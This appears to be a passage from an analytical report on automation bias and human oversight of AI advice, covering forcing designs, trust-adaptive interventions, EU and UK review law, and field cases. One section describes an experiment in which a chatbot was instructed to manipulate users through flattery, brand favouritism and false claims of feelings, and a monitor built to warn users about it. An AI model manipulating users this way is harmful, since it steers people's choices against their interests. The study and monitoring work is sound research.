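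Most of these figures come from older models. The medical answers date from July 2023 and the answers with explanations and sources from the summer of 2024, while Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, produced the fact-checking verdicts. The mazes and the market used simulated systems. People will probably still be reluctant to put effort into checking as models improve, but each check will find fewer errors if they become rarer and harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent model in these experiments, wrote the financial advice, but that advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't show how people handle a newer model's mistakes.

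## Making people think before they accept advice

Sources and evidence mainly help people who look at them, and many people never do. Cognitive forcing requires people to do some thinking before they can get or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, or explicitly rule out an alternative, to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

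### How a forcing step works

Suppose a doctor opens a patient's file and finds an AI system's diagnosis at the top. The doctor reads the symptoms with that diagnosis in mind, notices some that fit, and accepts it.

A designer can encourage a doctor to think before accepting an AI's diagnosis in several ways. The system can ask for the doctor's own diagnosis first, then show the AI's and allow a revision. If the two disagree, the doctor has a reason to look again. The system can also show its diagnosis only when the doctor clicks a button. It can make the doctor wait, which leaves time to form a hypothesis and compare it with the advice. Or it can give only part of the advice, such as the relevant symptoms without the conclusion. None of these methods guarantees that the doctor will think, because someone in a hurry can enter any diagnosis, click the button out of habit, or look at their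 phone until the wait is over.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a change in the effort people have to make. Sources make advice easier to check, whereas a forcing step makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. But the step adds no information, so it helps only people who could have spotted an error in the advice themselves. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that existing forcing steps still explain only the machine's own recommendation, so a doctor who starts to doubt it gets no help in comparing the other possible diagnoses.

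### The experiment with meals

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced forcing steps as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated their effect on carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the cases, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

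In the simple designs, participants saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
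| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given none. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, we can roughly estimate from the averages that participants given correct advice removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

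Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is a correlation, in which participants who liked and trusted a version more did worse when its advice was wrong. This could also mean that people who like an AI follow its wrong advice whatever the design. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their wish to use them often was only slightly lower (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), a difference that was not statistically significant.

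### Where forcing fails

Forcing has also failed on a more serious task, psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 373 people by Vejandla and colleagues, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. This may be because thinking longer is less useful there. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal may notice the rice, but a second look at a psychiatric case may not reveal whether the patient will become violent.

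Such explanations are hard to test. Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure how much people think while using a decision aid. If a forcing step fails, researchers may not know whether participants avoided the thinking or thought hard and still got the answer wrong.

Giving people only part of an explanation has had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Each suggested solution came with no explanation, part of one, or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the account based on effort, since a full explanation of a path is easy to check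 and a partial one leaves the user more to work out. Withholding too much can also lead people to give up on good advice, as many did in the jar task described earlier, where the AI only implied its answer.

A system can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which questions from an AI helped people tell sound from unsound reasoning better than explanations did.

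### Who benefits

People differ in their need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as a stable willingness to take on demanding thinking that nobody requires. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median on this trait and concluded that forcing people to think before accepting advice was more helpful to the half with the higher need for cognition.

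The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of entirely correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the increase was not significant. But the gains in finding the right ingredient were similar, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The psychiatric study gives the conclusion some support, since the failure there was most marked among people with a low need for cognition.

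Ibrahim and colleagues cite the meal experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition over-rely more, but its figures show the opposite. Without forcing, people with a high need for cognition accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low need, because the latter more often made a mistake of their own. Enjoying thinking evidently doesn't protect people from bad advice when the interface doesn't prompt them to think.

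People with a high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while those with a low need showed no such preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might therefore suit the second group. They did not test this, and an employer would have to give staff a personality questionnaire to apply it.

### Stepping in when trust is extreme

Using forcing on every decision takes a lot of time. Suppose a clerk handles 100 recommendations a day and waits 30 seconds for each, or 50 minutes in total. If a quarter of the recommendations are wrong and the wait lowers acceptance of those by 16 points, it prevents four wrong acceptances a day, one for every 12.5 minutes of waiting. If only 5% are wrong, it prevents fewer than one a day. Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the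 decision substantially.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used people's trust in an AI to decide when to intervene. Lay people answered 30 science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

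Everyone had therefore already gone through a forcing step, but trust still made a large difference. Doctors who had first disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Adding the same reasons every time worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

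Making participants with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice also improved their decisions on the science questions. When trust was low, the researchers instead displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice, which had little effect. The message was untrue, since no extra reasoning took place. If it had worked, it would have manipulated participants' trust in a small way. The waiting message in the meal experiment, "AI is processing the image", was also untrue.

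These results depend on people reporting their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to detect when it was high or low. A real product would have to keep asking users how much they trust it, which also adds friction. The fixed thresholds may not transfer to other systems either. The simulated assistants were right only 64% to 71% of the time, so trust of 9 or 10 was almost always excessive. For a system that is right 98% of the time, such trust may be justified, and intervening whenever trust is above 8 would mostly interrupt people who are right to accept the advice.

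### Prompts for writers

An essay has no single right answer, so a writing tool can't easily detect when its user relies on AI too much, but it can measure how much of the AI's text the user has taken over. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The AI gave complete answers only for the analytical task and an outline for the creative one, so the kind of task may explain part of the difference between the two forms of help.

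Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and the display seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing, but four people are too few to show that it changes how anyone writes. The display also doesn't show whether borrowed text is accurate. The suggestions in the main study were accurate, so a writer who borrowed from them was not necessarily making a mistake, but the display would look the same if they were false.

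### A second AI that watches the first

AI Watchdog is a prototype that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. It looks for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics introduced without the user asking, and harmful advice. When it detects one, an animated dog beside the chat barks and asks the user to reconsider the exchange.

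Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants in ten of its 28 replies.

| Help that participants received | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
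| Warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. With them, 13% of participants chose a hotel that the chatbot praised despite its lower rating and higher price, compared with 50% of those without help. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly from each other. Having to reply may have distracted participants from the message they were supposed to examine, though the researchers did not measure attention. Participants could also reply with a single meaningless word.

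Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. So the warnings changed some people's choices without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Perhaps people just became warier of the chatbot. The published compliance rates cover only manipulative suggestions, so they do not show whether people also rejected more of the good ones.

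A helper like this moves part of the trust problem to the helper. Someone who rejects a hotel because the dog barked is relying on the dog, which makes mistakes. Participants with dismissible warnings received about 13 alerts on average, and about four of them were for replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. A few of these alerts may have been justified, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies. At the same error rates, a user whose conversation contained one manipulative reply out of 28 would get about seven alerts, six of them false.

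Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent audits of it. They cite research on wearable fact-checkers in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information. Because a monitor reads every conversation, it could also learn which users are easiest to steer. They therefore want it to run on the user's own device, although their prototype sent the conversations to a server they ran.

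The exchange can still be worthwhile. A monitor has a narrower task than a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, so its two error rates are easier to measure. An independent supplier also gains nothing from the sale of a hotel room. That advantage disappears if the company behind the chatbot or an advertiser supplies the monitor.

### Habit, irritation and lost customers

People get used to interruptions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, though varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. People also disregarded warnings more often when they interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among physicians, and notes that some studies have found that forcing people to think before accepting advice can make automation bias worse. People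 would probably also pay less attention to a monitor whose alerts are usually false, and they can start answering a compulsory question without thinking about it.

Short experiments can't show how quickly this happens. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the test of AI Watchdog 30 to 40. Vance and colleagues ran a longitudinal study of security warnings that included field experiments, but responding to those warnings is a different kind of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which forcing steps at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. That research concerned doctors' own reasoning, not advice from AI. Even studies with professionals may not test decisions made at work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial with medical professionals,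 but measured diagnostic errors on written cases designed to provoke bias.

Thinking through advice before accepting it takes extra effort, but it can help people learn. In a study by Gajos and Mamykina, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people learned from an AI's recommendations only when they actively considered them. An employer who wants staff to keep their skills may therefore accept slower work.

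A company that sells a chatbot has less reason than a hospital to make people think before they accept advice. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the commercial ideal of "zero-friction" design exploits people's tendency to save mental effort and causes severe automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist systems with forcing steps. A hospital can require its doctors to enter a diagnosis before they see the system's advice, but a consumer app that makes people wait 30 seconds may lose them to one that answers at once. Warnings that users can dismiss take much less effort, but a company whose chatbot earns money by recommending hotels would still have a reason to leave them out.

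## Mandatory human review and how reviewers behave

A law can require a bank or a benefits office to have someone check what its software recommends. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application because it has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. An employee who reads the file can notice the mistake and approve the loan, but one who confirms 200 rejections an hour almost certainly won't. The bank can say that a person made the decision in either case.

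### The duties in EU and British law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore involve a human before the decision is made, or automate the decision under an exception and provide human intervention afterwards to anyone who asks.

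The AI Act has more detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and lending. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement if it is deemed disproportionate.

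None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices. Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but under the Act's transitional rules that date is for systems already on the market before the high-risk duties begin. A welfare office that buys a newly launched system in 2028 therefore can't wait until 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support learning among employees who work with AI, but they no longer have to ensure that those employees know enough about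 it.

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. For many decisions, British law therefore requires human review only afterwards, if the person affected asks for it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful.

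The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for a bank to automate loan decisions that its employees could make.

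In May, a draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, restored the wording about a right. The clarification about contracts survived only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage that can influence how courts read the law, according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

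### When a human decision still counts as automated

If an employee's click were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each automated result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

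The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her less information. Under the judgment, the test is how much the score actually influences the outcome, regardless of who formally decides. The Court did not say how much influence is enough, so it is unclear whether the test is met when a lender follows the score in, say, 60% of cases.

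The SCHUFA case involved two companies, but regulators take a similar view when the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from the British data protection authority that a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. European regulators likewise require more than "a token gesture". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that organisations presume a process to be automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it does not offer this as an interpretation of the law.

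An outsider can't easily tell whether a review was real, which is also a problem for the AI Act's exception for edited texts. One possible sign is how often reviewers disagree with the system, but this is a poor test when the system is accurate. Green notes that both sets of regulators warn against agreeing too often. Yet if a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides only 2 outputs in 100. If the organisation expected 10 overrides in 100 as proof of involvement, at least 8 of them would reject correct outputs.

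### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches provides the intended protection.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions often do not cover the most disputed uses, because judges and social workers who use risk scores already make the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, but Green cites many studies in which people rejected good advice and followed bad advice.

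The seven documents that require meaningful input do not define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must have the authority to disagree, must understand the system and must consider all the relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have that authority. Explanations meant to help them understand a system can make them trust its wrong answers more. Automation bias can also keep them from considering all the information, and in experiments it persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This is a problem for Article 14, since a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still be influenced by it.

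A system can also affect people who don't simply follow it. In simulated court cases, risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge might look at every document in the file and still decide differently because the score drew attention to risk.

Green also relies on an older argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff do, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is strongest when the reviewer and the system use the same information, and weaker when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as the fact that two applicants share a name.

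Green therefore also objects that a duty to review makes a flawed system easier to defend and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. Wisconsin's supreme court, for instance, allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can't improve sentences if it never changes them.

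The shift of blame occurred in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had no control over the software's quality.

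The two objections need different evidence. The first is a claim about behaviour, and a well-designed review could disprove it for a particular task. The second could hold even where review works fairly well, since a manager can still blame the reviewer for the errors that remain. Green would keep human involvement but require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

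### Professionals who accept wrong advice

A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the EDPS also cites, shows how much wrong advice can affect specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked. Each image came with a classification attributed to an AI system, and some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
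|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. As with hedged answers, their review increases the number of correct decisions only if the system's accuracy is below a limit, which here is *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and *s* is the share of correct outputs that they change to wrong ones.

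This limit is about 72% for the most experienced radiologists and about 49% for the least experienced. With a system more accurate than their limit, these reviewers would have made fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted every suggestion unread. This supports Green's claim that people often override systems for the worse. However, the calculation treats all errors as equal, whereas a hospital may accept several false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

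*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness with a language model. In this randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received sound recommendations throughout and scored 84.9% on average. The other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the average score on them by about 23 percentage points.

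All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This training evidently did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, though the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the difference may come from the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors.

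Reviewers may also fail to notice unfair advice. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, so a reviewer who recognises discrimination may still let it pass.

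### Review in police stations, courts and offices

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because nobody plants errors and the right answer often remains unknown. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in which, unusually, identity checks often revealed the right answer. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist and produced 42 matches that officers could consider. The officers judged 26 credible. They lost 4 of these people in the crowd and checked the other 22, of whom only 8 were the right person.

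The officers thus believed 62% of the matches, although only 19% turned out to be right. Green cites this gap. But the officers also rejected 16 matches. If all of those were wrong, the officers accepted 14 of the 30 wrong matches with known outcomes, an over-reliance rate of about 47%. Without any review, they would presumably have tried to stop all 42 people. Review therefore prevented up to half of the wrongful stops, but the officers still accepted more wrong matches than right ones.

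The evidence from Durham in northern England is less clear. Police there used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place in a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which raised concerns that they might rely on it too much and in effect turn it into an automated decision-maker. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove overreliance, since officers may have reached the same conclusions independently.

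Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This rate alone doesn't show that the algorithm was almost always right, because the advisers' working conditions could also have kept it low. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding the algorithm. Some managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

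More overrides do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increases the number of people in jail. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score that leaves out relevant facts, but this racial difference suggests that discretion can add bias to a decision.

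The time reviewers spend on each case can be short enough to rule out a serious review. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged claims when a treatment did not match the diagnoses the company accepted for it. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna defended the process as a simple way of sorting claims that speeds up payment. Many of the rejections may have been correct under its rules, but the doctors could hardly have known which ones.

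### Twelve assumptions that fail

These failures have different causes, so a single remedy is unlikely to address them all. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations make about human oversight and gives an example of how each can fail.

| Assumption | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky |
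| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| It does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A supervised decision is not automated | Durham officers frequently followed HART |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
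| Humans and machines do better together | Pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft struggled to override an automatic system before fatal crashes |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Review makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
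| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
| Reviewers intend to do it well | Australian welfare staff had targets that rewarded issuing many debt notices |

The EDPS chose these cases because something went wrong, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Some also only loosely fit the assumption they are meant to illustrate. The exam advisers, for example, did not review individual grades.

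In the Australian case, known as Robodebt, more knowledge would not have solved the problem. Between 2016 and 2019, the system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop them, but many processed them without proper review. Their targets prioritized the number of notices over accuracy, so an employee who examined each case carefully would have looked less productive than a colleague who did not.

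### Screeners who noticed bad scores

The best-known contrary evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For some time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the data behind the scores, so screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low.

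De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may not have caught every error, but they could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent, which the professionals in the European recruitment and lending experiments apparently could not.

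Screeners could compare a score with the caller's account and the family's records, which probably made this kind of error easier to notice. A flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to rate all poor families too high, would be harder to recognise because the scores would look consistent from one case to the next.

Screeners did correct for some of the model's limitations, though. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%, whereas the judges in Green's examples used their discretion to widen a racial disparity. The screeners said they looked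 at the whole situation and made allowances for what the score left out. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller gap does not by itself show that they chose the right families.

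## What makes human review catch errors

The screeners in Allegheny County could tell some bad scores from good ones, whereas the radiologists in the mammography study would have made a very accurate system worse. The trade-off behind the radiologists' accuracy limits applies to any review. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct and *f* the share of its right outputs that they wrongly change, review leaves fewer errors than the system would make alone only if

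c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions with software that is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers correct 30% of the errors. They correct 150 of the 500 wrong decisions. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 95 errors, so review leaves 55 fewer errors. If they wrongly change 2%, they add 190, and the office ends up with 40 more errors than without review.

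Review becomes harder to justify as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right decisions to spoil.

| System's error rate | Errors fixed (*c* = 30%) | Right decisions spoiled (*f* = 1%) | Net effect on errors | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 90 | 210 fewer | 3.3% |
| 5% | 150 | 95 | 55 fewer | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30 | 99 | 69 more | 0.3% |

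If leaving a wrong output in place does *k* times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the condition for review to be worthwhile becomes *k* × *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*). In the bottom row, *k* must be above 3.3. The office could also have people review only refusals. A mistaken override would then pay someone who isn't entitled to the money, which usually does less harm than denying someone income they are entitled to.

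### When people improve on the system

Experiments suggest that people often make good systems worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination in that analysis gained 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

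Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. The experiments cover many ways of working with AI, not just review. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across very different studies.

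In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people overrule accurate systems because they underestimate how good the systems are, trust human judgement more, and feel a need to contribute something. A legal duty to oversee the system may strengthen that need, since a reviewer who approves everything seems to be neglecting the job.

Reviewers need a realistic chance of seeing what the system missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five preconditions: the relevant information is available, the reviewer notices it, the reviewer interprets it correctly, the reviewer is able to act, and a suitable action is feasible in the time left. An error can get through if any of these is missing.

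### Knowledge, time and authority

The EDPS recommends that training include real cases in which the system was wrong, because in studies, direct exposure to failures has reduced automation bias. Training does not eliminate the bias, however. Reviewers also need to know the subject, and they may lose that knowledge if they rely on the system for most of their work. An office could counter this by having staff decide some cases without the system.

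Even experts can review poorly when they have too little time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded participants' opinions but not how many grading errors they caught, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors.

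Thorough review of the benefits office's 10,000 decisions, at five minutes per case, would take about 833 hours. If that removed 55 errors, it would take about 15 hours of work per error, and the office might achieve more by spending some of those hours improving the software.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system without fearing trouble from their managers, which many of the Polish job advisers lacked. Some existing procedures require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, and Green says researchers should test these practices. Such requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreeing easier than overriding, so they probably lower both *f* and *c*. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements would reduce the difference in effort.

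Responsibility also has to be clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other.

### Independent evidence and judgement

A reviewer who sees only the system's output and its explanation has little to check them against. In a benefits office, for example, a bank statement or a phone call to the applicant could reveal a mistake the software had no way to detect.

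Asking the AI again is a poor substitute for human review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but for 191 of these (21%), their label differed from the one human coders had chosen. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a model that repeats its answer does not independently confirm it.

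Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the system's. The forcing experiments showed that answering first can reduce over-reliance. It also lets managers compare first and final decisions to see how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's. But staff have to decide every case themselves, which removes much of the time saved by automation. The EDPS suggests recording a decision first for tasks that are not urgent.

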